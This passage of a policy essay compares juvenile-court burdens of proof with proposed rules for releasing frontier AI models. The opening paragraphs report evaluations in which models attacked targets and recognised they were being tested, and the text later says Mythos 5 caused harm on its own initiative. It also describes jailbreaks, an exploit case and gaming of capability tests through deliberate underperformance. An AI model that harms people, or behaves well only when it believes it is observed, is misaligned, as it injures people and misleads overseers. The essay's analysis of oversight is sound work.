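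Newer Anthropic models attacked much less in the 100 scenarios, but they also more often raised the possibility that they were being tested, although Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not say how much of the improvement came from better values and how much from recognising the test. Judges face the same uncertainty about good conduct in juvenile hall, where the young person knows that staff are writing reports.

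Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 had called its targets simulated when they were real. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so its attacks may not show what it would do to a real person, but under this advice they still matter. This makes the developer's burden heavier, because its model's failures count even if the model thought nothing was at stake, while its successes may count for less if the model knew it was under observation.

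### How a safety case puts the evidence together

No single test can support a release on its own. A safety case is meant to explain why several pieces of evidence, taken together, are enough. Suppose a developer wants to offer a model to the public with a filter against weapons biology. A much simplified case might contain:

- **Claim:** the service will not give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon.
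- **Argument:** to get that help, a novice would have to bypass the filter repeatedly, and the monitoring team would close the account before they had learned enough.
- **Evidence:** 40 specialists spent a month attacking the filter and got only fragments of useful advice. The monitoring team caught 19 of 20 test accounts that the developer had set up to behave suspiciously.
- **Conditions of use:** the developer hosts the model, customers cannot retrain it, and the case lapses if anyone reports a reliable bypass.

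The structure lets a critic challenge each step. The specialists may have been less persistent than a real attacker. Monitoring caught 19 of 20 accounts, but with so few accounts the true miss rate could still be about 20%. A novice might also spread the questions over several accounts, a possibility the argument leaves out. And the case doesn't support publishing the weights, because it relies on a filter and a monitoring team that a downloaded copy would not have.

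*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but not enough of the method. Safety engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power start a case early in development and update it until the system is retired. AI safety cases have mostly come at the end of development, and amount to saying that the model is safe because tests found nothing seriously wrong. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe to fly because engineers designed it to reduce known hazards, and testing is only one part of the case for it.

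They also find weak links between evidence and conclusions. In one published example, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is sufficient. They warn of "paper safety", where a case becomes a bureaucratic exercise to approve a decision the company has already made. Their own outline covers two hazards: weapons capability and a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims. For each, they ask what the developer did during training, at release and afterwards.

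The best reply is that AI developers cannot yet calculate how a change in training data will affect a model's behavior in a new situation, the way an aircraft engineer can calculate how a thicker blade will behave when a bird hits it. They have to find out by testing. A release decision also has to be made on a particular date, and a safety case for that decision can be useful even if it does not cover the model's whole life. Feakins and colleagues accept part of this. They expect many quantitative methods from older industries to work poorly for frontier AI, and they think existing tests could form an important part of a better safety case.

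But the Anthropic experiments support the critics on one important point. Two models with similar scores on the dilemmas performed differently in the audit because they had been trained differently, so a case that starts with the finished model can leave out the training that determines what the score means. Developers may not be able to predict the effects of training, but they can record how they trained the model and explain why a test result should still hold.

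A good safety case also has to specify how much remaining risk is acceptable. Under the British regulatory principle of "as low as reasonably practicable", a company keeps reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This is easier for a developer to prove than perfect safety. The principle is less helpful if every practicable precaution still leaves a serious chance of catastrophe. The decision then depends again on how the harm compares with the benefit.

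### How accurate are forecasts about young people?

A developer can put a model through 300 simulated temptations, which no court can do with a teenager. But forecasts about people are easier to check, because researchers can follow thousands of assessed people for years and count how often the forecasts were wrong. Frontier models are few and change quickly, so there is no comparable record of how often a model that passed a given test went on to cause harm.

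Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012) reviewed structured risk assessments in the *BMJ*, using data on 24,827 people from 73 samples. These tools score a person on factors such as past violence and drug use. Typically, only 41% of the people whom the violence tools rated as higher risk later committed violence. The tools were better at identifying low risk, as typically 91% of people with that rating committed no later violence. Most participants were adults, although the review included a tool designed for adolescents, and the figures would change in a group with more or less violence overall.

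Suppose the same figures held for 17-year-olds at transfer hearings, and the only issue was future violence. In Minnesota, a young person with a low-risk rating would have a 91% chance of staying non-violent, enough to meet a 75% standard, while one with a higher-risk rating would have a 59% chance and would lose. In California, where the prosecutor has the burden, the prosecutor would lose the higher-risk case because the chance of violence would be only 41%.

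## How would a presumptive rule for AI release work?

Each way of sending a teenager to adult court has a rough counterpart in decisions about AI release.

| Juvenile law | AI counterpart | Who has to justify what | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary waiver | A regulator can restrict a release | Regulator: the restriction is warranted | The European Commission's power to restrict a model already on the market |
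| Presumptive waiver | A model that meets a trigger stays at its current tier | Developer: the wider release is safe enough | The EU's presumption based on computing power, although it adds duties and does not block release |
| Statutory exclusion | A law bars a class of models from a tier | Nobody, once the model falls in the class | Toh and Jain's rule against publishing the weights of frontier models |
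| Direct file | An agency restricts a model by order, with no hearing | Nobody beforehand | The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic |
| Reverse waiver | The developer later asks the agency to relax a restriction | Usually the developer | Anthropic's talks with the government after that letter |
| Blended sentencing | The release goes ahead, with restrictions that take effect if a set event occurs | Whoever says the event has occurred | Conditions for stopping that a developer writes down in advance |

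The match is loose, because a young person usually starts in the lighter system and a new model does not.

A presumption is too slow for an emergency, so a legislature could combine several of these devices. A bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, would also allow immediate orders, but each would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The government could therefore act alone at first, as a prosecutor does under direct file, but within three days it would need to go to a judge, in a process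 closer to discretionary waiver.

The AI counterpart of a blended sentence needs a clear event to trigger its restrictions, because a condition like "if the model proves dangerous" would restart the argument. For a model with hacking skills, the event might be a serious jailbreak (a way around its safeguards). Anthropic and several partners have proposed scoring jailbreaks on four points: how much ability the jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could use it in a real attack, and how easy it is to find. A release order could set the score at which access is again limited to vetted users.

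### The procedure

A presumptive rule could have six steps:

1. Before moving a covered model to a wider tier, the developer notifies the regulator and hands over all its relevant test results, including the bad ones.
2. The regulator has ten days to show in writing that the model meets a trigger. If it cannot, the developer may go ahead.
3. If the model meets the trigger, it stays at its current tier while the developer presents evidence that the wider release is safe enough. The regulator's testers may respond.
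4. An official who did not run the tests decides within 30 days of a complete filing, using the standard of proof for that tier.
5. The official approves the release, approves it with conditions or refuses it, and gives written reasons.
6. The developer can appeal to a court, or apply again when it has new evidence.

These steps begin when a company is about to release a model. ARI would also treat internal use as deployment, because a model can become dangerously capable before anyone outside the company has access to it.

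### What should trigger the presumption?

The trigger for the presumption could be computing power, which the EU uses, a test of what the model can do now, or a record of past incidents involving the model.

Computing power makes an especially practical threshold because officials can know it before training starts. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that a high threshold affects only a few companies, each once or twice a year, and that complying would cost little compared with training. But the argument holds only if the most capable models keep needing the most computing power, and Belfield accepts that significant algorithmic improvements would weaken it. For that reason, ARI would have the regulator review the threshold at fixed intervals.

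Computing power is therefore better for deciding which models need a test than for deciding who carries the burden of proof. Toh and Jain similarly use it as a floor, and would use tests of dangerous capabilities to settle most questions about their strictest tier. They also score autonomy on a five-level scale, from a system that only answers prompts to one that can acquire resources or change how it is deployed. A score in the top two levels pushes a system towards the strictest tier even if its other scores would not.

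The US government already has the beginnings of a capability trigger in the hacking tests under the June executive order, which NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls the scaffolding for a workable mandatory system.

If an incident trigger counted every report against a company's next release, companies that monitor their models closely would face a heavier burden than those that never looked, because they will find more incidents. The rule could instead count only serious, confirmed incidents, and treat a failure to report one as a trigger in itself.

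### The regulator's first showing

Like a prosecutor in juvenile court, the regulator should have to show that the case meets the trigger for the presumption before the burden of proof shifts to the developer. It should have to show that this is more likely than not and give the developer its evidence.

The June letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and gave no specific details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials had described a possible jailbreak only verbally. Anthropic complied, but said it was willing to let the government block unsafe models under a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." A company cannot rebut a concern without knowing its details. If those details are classified, the regulator could show them to company employees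 with security clearance.

### The developer's rebuttal

A developer could argue that the trigger test gave the wrong result, that safeguards make the model safe at the proposed tier, or that the release would add little to what people can already do.

Anthropic used the last two arguments in June. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own less capable Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all eight could do it. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it blocked harmless coding requests more often too. The government's testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic reports, found both extraordinarily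 strong.

The comparison with other models was good evidence about that particular jailbreak. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford who reviewed an analysis of the research, also found no risks beyond those shared by other public models.

But if every developer can defend a new model by comparing it with the last release, the danger can rise a little each time without anyone having to justify the total increase. The rule could allow comparison only with models that have already passed the same review and with weights that people can already download, because no regulator can take back downloaded weights.

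### A standard of proof for each tier

The standard should rise as mistakes become harder to correct. The percentages below are illustrative. The last column uses the earlier formula to show how much worse a wrong release must be than a wrong restriction to justify each standard.

| Proposed move | What the developer must show | How sure the official must be | Implied ratio of harms |
|---|---|---|---|
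| Internal use to vetted users | It screens users, monitors them and can cut them off | The developer only has to produce evidence; the regulator must justify a refusal | 1 or less |
| Vetted users to public access with safeguards | The safeguards stop realistic attackers from getting serious help | 75% | 3 |
| Public access with few safeguards | The model gives no serious help even without the extra safeguards | 90% | 9 |
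| Open weights | The same, even after other people retrain the model | 99% | 99 |

These figures might suit a model that helps with hacking, but they would be far too low for one that could help someone start a pandemic. The harm from a pandemic could be many thousands of times greater than the loss from delaying release.

At the top tier, the presumption would come close to a ban. A model that meets a capability trigger has the dangerous ability by definition, and its developer can't rely on safeguards that others can remove. The developer could still win by showing that the test was wrong or that the weights of an equally capable model were already online. Toh and Jain would allow no such exceptions for frontier models. The presumption is better than a ban if circumstances change often enough to justify hearings that most applicants will lose.

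### Who decides, and who checks the decision?

An official who did not test the model should decide on its release, just as a judge rules on a juvenile's transfer after a probation officer writes a report. CAISI could test the model and write the report. Toh and Jain would have an independent body certify each system's tier. ARI would let private organisations help with testing but reserve every binding decision for the government.

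In the United States, the decision-maker would need a statute. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit system by executive order without existing authority or a new law from Congress.

The regulator should state in writing which piece of evidence fell short, in enough detail for a court to review the decision, as *Kent* required. Instructions for breaking a safeguard can go in a confidential annex. A refusal need not be final. Belfield suggests that when tests don't show acceptable safety, the regulator could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. The EU's six-month wait for some reassessments would be too long, because a developer may have a better filter in a few weeks.

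The model should stay at its current tier during an appeal. Otherwise, the developer could win in practice just by filing. The court should move quickly for the same reason. The Center for American Progress wants courts to review any restriction on a model, along with mandatory disclosure and possibly a way for Congress to override the decision.

### When the agency misses its deadline

Suppose the regulator receives 25 applications in a year and finishes 15 on time. If a missed deadline counts as approval, ten models that met a danger trigger are released without a decision. If it counts as refusal, ten developers are left waiting with no reasons and nothing to appeal. The rule for missed deadlines can therefore matter more than the standard of proof.

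American law on new chemicals has used both defaults. Under the original 1976 act, a company could start production if the Environmental Protection Agency did not act within a review period, normally 90 days. Since 2016, the agency has had to reach a finding before production can start, and its reviews have often run late.

ARI's blueprint also contains both kinds of default, one favouring the developer and one favouring the government. An emergency order lapses if the court does not rule within a fixed period. But if the developer and the government disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, development or deployment stops until they resolve the disagreement.

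The default could instead depend on whether anyone can undo the release. If the regulator missed its deadline for a hosted model, the developer could release it provisionally, and the regulator could still end the release by giving reasons. If the regulator missed its deadline for an open-weight release, the model would keep its current status, but the developer could ask a court to order a decision within, say, two weeks.

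Either side could abuse the deadline. An overworked agency might refuse every release just before time runs out, which is why a refusal needs specific reasons. A developer might overwhelm the agency with documents, so the clock should start only when the filing is complete. The agency should have a few days to say what is missing, and after that it should lose the right to object that the filing is incomplete.

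The U.S. Constitution might settle part of the question. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to license a film or go to court within a short, fixed period, and put the burden of proof on the censor. Whether model weights count as speech is unsettled. If they do, the presumption would be most vulnerable to constitutional challenge when applied to open weights, even though the practical argument for it is strongest there.

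### Staying just under the trigger

In juvenile court, the prosecutor can manipulate what triggers the presumption by choosing the charge, while in an AI case the developer can do so because it controls the training and often the tests.

A developer could avoid a computing threshold by stopping training just below it, or by improving the model afterwards in ways that don't count toward it. ARI's threshold covers a company only if it uses at least 10^26 operations to train one model and spends at least $100 million a year on training. A company that trained an enormous model for a total of $90 million would not be covered. Letting either condition trigger a capability test would close that gap, but it would also mean testing some harmless models.

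A developer could also game a capability test by training the model to do badly on the kinds of task it covers, or by running the model without the tools that real users would give it. The regulator should therefore run the deciding test itself, with the safeguards off and with good tools. It should also retest any model that scores just below the trigger. If the trigger is a score of 60 and repeat tests vary by about five points, a model that scores 57 needs more testing before anyone relies on the result.

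The rule also has to cover updates, or a company could get approval for a modest model and then upgrade it. A change that raises the score by more than a set amount should count as a new model. Fable and Mythos would count as one model with two sets of terms, so the capability finding for one would apply to both.

### Choosing the trigger to fit the company

A presumption is supposed to replace official discretion with a rule, but an agency that can freely choose what triggers the presumption keeps that discretion. It could pick a test on which one company's model excels, or lower the score that triggers the presumption a week before a rival's launch.

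The June order leaves room for this because its hacking tests are classified. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI and Cybersecurity* notes that the order also gives no criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election but not to its Democratic counterpart. Nothing suggests this has happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if it did. O'Brien reports Representative Trahan's complaint that the June restrictions involved no law, process or oversight.

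Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew the test tasks could train its model for them. A regulator could disclose the ability being tested, such as breaking into a well-defended company network without human help, and the passing score, but keep the tasks secret. It should apply a new trigger only to later applications and give the same test to every model above the computing threshold. An outside reviewer with security clearance could check that the regulator did both.

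### Can the evidence come back in a lawsuit?

A developer that has to rebut a presumption will write down what might go wrong with its model. If the model later hurts someone, that person's lawyer will want those documents. Unlike a young person at a transfer hearing, a company has no privilege against self-incrimination, so any limit on using the documents against it later has to rest on practical grounds.

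The practical reason is to encourage candour, mainly about bad news. A developer will submit favourable results anyway, because it loses without them. But its safety team may stop making estimates if it expects a jury to hear that it once put the chance of serious misuse at 5%, and the duty to hand over all results would then yield less information.

The argument against keeping filed documents out of court is that injury law matters most when a company knew of a serious weakness and released the model anyway. With that protection, a developer could send its worst findings to the regulator, and victims could not use them. The public also has an interest in seeing the evidence, since it bears the risk and takes no part in the hearing.

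ARI's blueprint is fairly strict in that passing an examination would give a developer no immunity, safe harbour or presumption against liability. Developers would publish test results when they release a model to the public, but their filings on automated research would be confidential. The regulator could never penalise a company for a truthful disclosure alone. These protections would reassure a company more about penalties from the regulator than about liability before a jury.

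A 2005 federal law generally keeps the safety analyses that American hospitals send to specialist organisations out of lawsuits, but it does not protect patients' medical records. An AI rule could similarly protect the risk analysis that a developer writes for its application and leave the test logs, release dates and internal messages available as evidence. It could also follow California's *Macias* decision and let the other side use the analysis if the developer contradicts it at trial. A developer that lied or withheld results would lose the protection.

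Suppose criminals use a model to shut down a hospital, and the hospital sues. It could obtain the log showing that testers had bypassed the model's filter in March, and proof that the company released the model in April without fixing it, but not the memo estimating the chance of misuse. That memo might be the best evidence that managers understood the danger. Losing it is worth accepting only if the regulator reads such memos and can act on them. If the regulator only collects filings, the public's interest in disclosure should take priority.

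### One model under three rules

Calder, an invented company, has a model called Osprey with strong hacking skills. About 300 approved security teams use it. Calder wants to offer it to the public with a filter that blocks dangerous requests. The evidence is as follows:

- With its safeguards off, Osprey breaks into 14 of 20 test networks. The published trigger is ten.
- Fifty paid attackers spent four weeks on the filter. They found two narrow jailbreaks, which Calder fixed, and no general one.
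- The regulator's testers beat the filter in three of 30 attempts by dividing an attack into innocent-looking questions and asking them from several accounts.
- Existing public models can do most of what those three attempts achieved, but not the final stage of the most serious one.
- Approved users have caused no serious incident in six months, although that says little about criminals.

The official estimates a 70% chance that public access would be safe enough. In this example, the discretionary rule requires the regulator to show that danger is more likely than not. The presumptive rule requires Calder to show safety to the 75% standard, and the categorical rule bars public access to any model above the trigger.

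| Rule | First decision (70% likely to be safe) | After Calder improves the safeguards (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Discretionary | Public access | Public access |
| Presumptive | Vetted users only | Public access, with conditions |
| Categorical | Vetted users only | Vetted users only |

Under the discretionary rule, Osprey becomes publicly available at once, with the weakness unfixed. Calder may fix it, but the decision gives Calder no reason to hurry.

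Under the presumptive rule, Calder learns from the refusal that the problem is the use of several accounts. Seven weeks later the company returns with software that links related accounts, and the regulator's testers fail in all 60 new attempts. By the rule of three, the true success rate could still be about 5%. The new system also blocks 4% of harmless coding requests, up from 1%. The official raises the estimate to 80% and approves the release, on condition that Calder again limits Osprey to vetted users if anyone confirms a general jailbreak.

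The outcome under the categorical rule is the same both times. Even a perfect filter would not change it, because the trigger test runs with the filter off. But nobody has to pay for a hearing, and Calder knows the outcome on the day of the test.

The best rule here depends on how much worse a wrong release would be than a wrong restriction. By the earlier formula, holding Osprey back at 70% was right if a wrong release would be more than about 2.3 times as bad, and releasing it at 80% was right if it would be less than four times as bad. The presumption therefore gets both decisions right only if the ratio is between those two figures. The discretionary rule does better below that range, and the categorical rule does better above it. The range is narrow, but a legislature that thinks a wrong release is nine times as bad could raise the standard to 90%. Calder would then lose both times but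 could still return with better evidence, which would make no difference under the categorical rule.

### Practical objections

The public may wait longer for a new model than the June executive order suggests. An early draft gave the government 90 days to review a model, and the signed version gave it 30, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. But Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that those 30 days come before trusted partners get the model, and the public normally gets it after they do. OpenAI objected to its own limited preview because the preview kept the best tools from cyber defenders, among others.

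A tiered rule would partly solve this problem, because defenders can use the model while the developer argues for wider access. That works only if the vetted tier is reasonably large. OpenAI's preview covered roughly 20 customers, which would leave out nearly every hospital and town council that criminals attack. Developers could also submit results during training, so that officials see them before the 30 days begin. Some delay would remain, and it would do harm with no benefit if the model is safe.

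A presumptive rule would give large firms an advantage. If preparing a rebuttal costs $2 million, that is 2% of a $100 million training budget but 40% of a $5 million one. Exempting small companies would help, but it would conflict with the purpose of a capability trigger, which is to catch dangerous models whoever makes them. The regulator could instead run the main tests itself, either at public expense or funded by fees that rise with revenue.

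The present arrangement may be worse for small firms. O'Brien reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the GPT-5.6 release with the Commerce Secretary two days before the preview. A start-up is unlikely to get the same access. It would be better off with a published trigger and a deadline, even if the paperwork cost it more than it cost OpenAI.

The developer bears the burden of producing the evidence, but someone still has to check it. If five developers each made five applications a year, and each application took a team four weeks, two teams could barely keep up even if the applications arrived evenly. Companies tend to answer each other's launches, so applications would cluster and the agency would need spare staff. If every minor update required an application, there could be hundreds a year. ARI thinks the government can keep the necessary expertise but probably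 can't examine every developer continuously, and it would bring in accredited private testers once enough good ones exist. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that most of what such systems depend on, including the thresholds and the assessors, doesn't exist yet. A legislature that can't fund the agency should narrow the trigger for applications before it passes the presumption.

Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that the June restrictions threaten to slow American companies and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. Stamos called the action against Fable "about the dumbest thing" an administration that wanted to beat China could do.

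Unlike a ban, the presumption can adjust to what foreign developers release. If a Chinese company publishes the weights of a model with the same hacking capabilities, an American developer can cite that in its rebuttal, and should often win. But the least careful developer abroad would then weaken the rule at home, much as OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements in response to a competitor's conduct. The rule could apply to foreign models hosted for American customers, but it would do little about weights that people download from abroad. It would protect the public best when American developers are well ahead, which is also when delay would hurt their competitive position least.

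## Where does the comparison fail, and does product licensing fit better?

A teenager who is wrongly transferred can lose decades of freedom. A company that is refused a release loses sales, and it cannot claim the liberty interest that led the U.S. Supreme Court to raise the standard of proof in *Addington*. Delay can still ruin a small developer and deprive its customers of something useful, but a legislature can count those losses as part of the harm of a wrong restriction.

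The law also presumes a young defendant innocent until trial, so it is awkward to make him earn lighter treatment because of an offence that nobody has proved. Nobody is accused in a release hearing, so someone can think Minnesota's presumption unjust and still want one for AI models. Minnesota's courts upheld the state's presumption, but that is no evidence that one for AI would be wise.

### A company speaks for the model

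In juvenile court, the burden of proof falls on the person the judge is assessing. An AI model has no legal standing, so its developer must carry the burden instead. Some legislators want models to remain without standing. Idaho has a law against AI personhood, and state senator Tammy Nichols, quoted in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, defends it partly as a way to protect "individual accountability".

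This removes one unfairness, because a large developer can pay for tests that a teenager's family could never afford. But it also separates the party making the argument from the people who would suffer if the argument is wrong. Leo would suffer much of the harm from a bad decision about him. A developer earns money from a release whether or not the model is ready, and strangers may suffer most of the harm if it is not. The developer also trains the model and can train it specifically to pass the test. A regulator therefore has to check a developer's evidence more closely than a judge checks a psychologist's report.

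Well before the current models existed, Scherer (2016) asked in *Digital Analogues (Intro)* how American courts might assign responsibility when an AI system causes harm, and suggested treating AI systems like corporations, animals, employees, children or prisoners. A system treated like a child might begin with very few rights and gain more as it "matures", while its owner has duties like a parent's. If it were treated like a prisoner, it might instead begin with full civil rights and lose some if it breaks the law.

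Those two analogies imply opposite burdens of proof, though the essay does not discuss such burdens or juvenile courts. Whoever wants to change how a system is treated has to justify the change, whether that means giving more freedom to a system that starts like a child or restricting one that starts with an adult's rights.

Liability law for animals works more like a presumption. The owner of a pet wolf must pay for the harm it does even if it had always been tame, whereas the owner of a Chihuahua generally pays only if he knew the dog was dangerous. Scherer suggested treating autonomous weapons like wolves, and systems with a proven safety record like domestic animals. However, this rule applies after the harm is done, which is too late if the damage is more than the owner could pay for.

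Scherer (2016), in *Digital Analogues (Part 2)*, discussed corporations first and promised further essays on other analogues. The debate about AI personhood still relies on some of these analogues. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, which is wary of AI personhood, predicts that supporters will argue from the rights of corporations and intelligent animals. A release rule can avoid that debate because it only has to specify what the company must show.

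### An alleged act and a future use

A transfer hearing follows an accusation that a particular person did a particular thing. When a developer asks to release a model, there may be no incident, and any harm may depend on what strangers later do with it.

This weakens the case for a presumption, because an ability is weaker grounds for suspicion than an alleged robbery. Nobody presumes that a locksmith is a burglar because he can open other people's doors. But a publicly available model is more like a locksmith who opens doors for any caller, thousands of times a day. The suspicion then falls on the callers, and the locksmith has to show how he checks them.

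Much of the list in *Kent*, such as the defendant's maturity, therefore has no use in judging the risk that other people will misuse a model. For that, a regulator needs to know who will have access, how hard they will try to misuse it and what the safeguards will stop. The comparison is closer when a model causes harm on its own initiative, as Mythos 5 did in UK AISI's July test, because the model's tendencies then matter in much the way a teenager's do.

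A capability also has an advantage over an accusation as a trigger, because it can be retested quickly. A developer that disputes a test result can ask for another test the next week, whereas Jordan Brown waited nine years for a court to find the evidence against him insufficient.

### Growing up, retraining and copying

Amenability assumes that a young person will change gradually, with help, before a certain age. A model has no such deadline, and its developer can retrain it in weeks, replace it with another model or leave it at its present tier indefinitely. A refusal therefore does less lasting damage than the transfer of a teenager, who cannot relive those years. This favours putting the burden of proof on the developer. Delay can still hurt the developer commercially, because a model that waits six months may be obsolete when it gets permission, but the developer can use what it learned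 on the next model.

Copying an AI model makes a mistake about its safety more serious. Suppose judges keep 100 young people in juvenile court and each has a 10% chance of committing another violent offence. About ten will do so, at different times and places, and the courts can learn from the early cases. Suppose instead that a regulator releases one model with a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and 100 companies install it. Most likely nothing happens, but if the flaw exists, all 100 companies have it, and one published attack could work against all of them. The average number of failures is ten in both examples, but a legislature especially worried about simultaneous failures has a reason to require stronger evidence for the model.

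### Who bears a mistake

Wrongly transferring a young person to adult court harms mainly him and his family. Wrongly keeping him in juvenile court may lead to a terrible crime, but one person can usually hurt only a limited number of people. Wrongly releasing an AI model can hurt people in many countries who had no part in the decision, and if the developer published the weights, nobody can recall them. This is the best reason to be stricter with some AI models than with almost any teenager.

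The scale of possible harm supports a heavy burden of proof for very few models. Most releases, including most mistaken ones, will not cause a catastrophe, and a rule that treated every chatbot as a possible disaster would impose large costs for little protection. A heavy burden is justified only once there is evidence that the model has a dangerous ability.

Four parts of presumptive waiver still apply despite all these differences: a published trigger, a fixed order for presenting evidence, written reasons, and a known result if the evidence is inconclusive. They are useful whenever an official with power over somebody has to make an uncertain forecast. But none of them is unique to juvenile law, since regulators of drugs and chemicals use versions of them to judge products.

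### Drugs: the maker must show safety

Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, nobody may sell a new drug in the United States without an approved application, so a drug stays off the market while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is undecided. The FDA can refuse approval if tests show that the drug is unsafe. It can also refuse if the results do not show that the drug is safe, or if there is too little information to tell, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Refusal to approve an NDA*. The maker must also provide substantial evidence, from adequate and well-controlled studies, that the drug works.

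The maker gets written notice and an opportunity for a hearing. It must explain why it left out the report of any study it sponsored, which makes it harder to submit only favourable results. The regulation also applies the safety and effectiveness criteria differently to drugs for life-threatening or severely debilitating illnesses. The earlier threshold formula supports this, because wrongly withholding a drug does more harm when patients have few other treatments.

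A drug's maker can lose approval by failing to produce evidence. In *USV Pharmaceutical Corp. v. Weinberger* (1973), the Supreme Court described a company that submitted no adequate and well-controlled studies to support its claims for drugs containing citrus bioflavonoid. The FDA withdrew approval of the drugs without having to prove that they were useless.

### Supplements: the government must show danger

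Dietary supplements get the opposite treatment. Since 1994, the government has had to prove every element of its case that a supplement is unsafe, and the court decides without deferring to the FDA, according to the U.S. Code's *Food and Drugs* title. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Dietary Supplements* notes that the FDA generally does not act until something goes wrong with a product already on sale.

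This rule has a reasonable defence. The SupplySide Supplement Journal's *FD&C* cites the food lawyer Peter Barton Hutt, who points out that the government has the same burden for ordinary food. Many supplements contain things people have eaten for centuries, so a long record of use takes the place of a trial, but a new frontier model has no such record.

The American supplement market had about 4,000 products and $4 billion in sales in 1994, and sales have since reached $72 billion, according to Traver (2023). The light burden probably helped, though demand could have grown under a stricter law too. The figures do not show how many people the products harmed.

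Ephedra, a stimulant sold for weight loss, is the best-known test of the rule. The FDA banned supplements containing ephedrine alkaloids in 2004, after years of reports of heart attacks, strokes and deaths. The dispute continued after the ban. *Hi-Tech Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Crawford* records that the government filed a case against one company's products on February 22, 2006, and that federal marshals seized them the next day. The government could act quickly once it had evidence, but customers had been taking ephedra during the years it spent gathering it.

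The law sets a compromise for some new dietary ingredients. A supplement containing one is illegal if there is "inadequate information to provide reasonable assurance" of the ingredient's safety. The government still has the burden of proof, but it can meet that burden by proving that the evidence is inadequate, which is much easier than proving that the ingredient is dangerous.

An AI law could do the same. In the earlier example, the discretionary rule let Calder release Osprey at once. If the regulator had only needed to show that Calder's evidence left a serious gap, it could have pointed to the attacks from several accounts. A legislature uncomfortable with putting the burden on developers could give the regulator this lighter burden and still get much of the same protection.

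### Chemicals: a burden the agency could not meet

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict chemicals already in use, but only if it found an unreasonable risk and chose the "least burdensome" adequate remedy. The EPA began work on asbestos in 1979. A panel reviewed over a hundred studies, and in 1989 the agency issued a rule banning most asbestos products in stages. It estimated that the ban would save 148 or 202 lives, depending on the method, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5 million per life.

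Companies challenged the ban, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned most of it in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The EPA had compared a ban with taking no further action. The court said the agency should have started with the mildest option, worked out its costs and benefits, and then done the same for each stricter one. To justify a ban, the agency had to show that none of the milder options would be adequate. With ten products and five milder options for each, that could mean fifty separate analyses before the first ban.

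The EPA's own analysis was part of the problem. The agency counted lives saved only up to 2000, although asbestos diseases can take decades to appear. It refused to consider the dangers of substitutes, even those known to cause cancer. For asbestos pipe, its figures implied a cost of $43 million to $76 million per life saved. A better analysis might have saved parts of the rule, but the agency had already spent ten years on it.

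After the decision, the EPA never again tried to use this power to prohibit a chemical's use before Congress changed the law, Rothschild (2024) writes. In the act's first 40 years, the agency issued only one final, enforceable rule under it restricting an existing chemical, according to Mondaq's *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished*. How many people died as a result is less clear. The EPA's estimate left out all benefits after 2000, but the court thought it exaggerated the earlier ones by ignoring better workplace controls.

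AI legislation could easily recreate this burden. If a law lets a regulator block a release only when "no less restrictive measure" would work, the regulator might have to show that every filter, usage limit and monitoring scheme the developer could suggest would fail. Under a presumptive rule, the developer must propose the milder measure and show that it works.

### What changed in 2016

Toxic-Free Future's *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety* explains that Congress removed TSCA's "least burdensome" requirement when it rewrote the law in 2016. The advocacy group credits the new law with restrictions on two toxic solvents, trichloroethylene and methylene chloride. But the EPA still has to justify its restrictions on existing chemicals. In 2023, GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the EPA had missed all but one of its deadlines after the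 initial planning step for the first ten chemicals.

The courts took even longer to test the new system. At the start of 2026, no court had ruled on a restriction that followed the risk evaluations required since 2016, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *What to Expect Under TSCA in 2026*. On September 15, the Fifth Circuit overturned the EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride and its finding of unreasonable risk. Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*, reports that the court found the agency's analysis arbitrary and unsupported by substantial evidence. The EPA had lost the asbestos case in the same court 35 years earlier, when the "least burdensome" test still applied.

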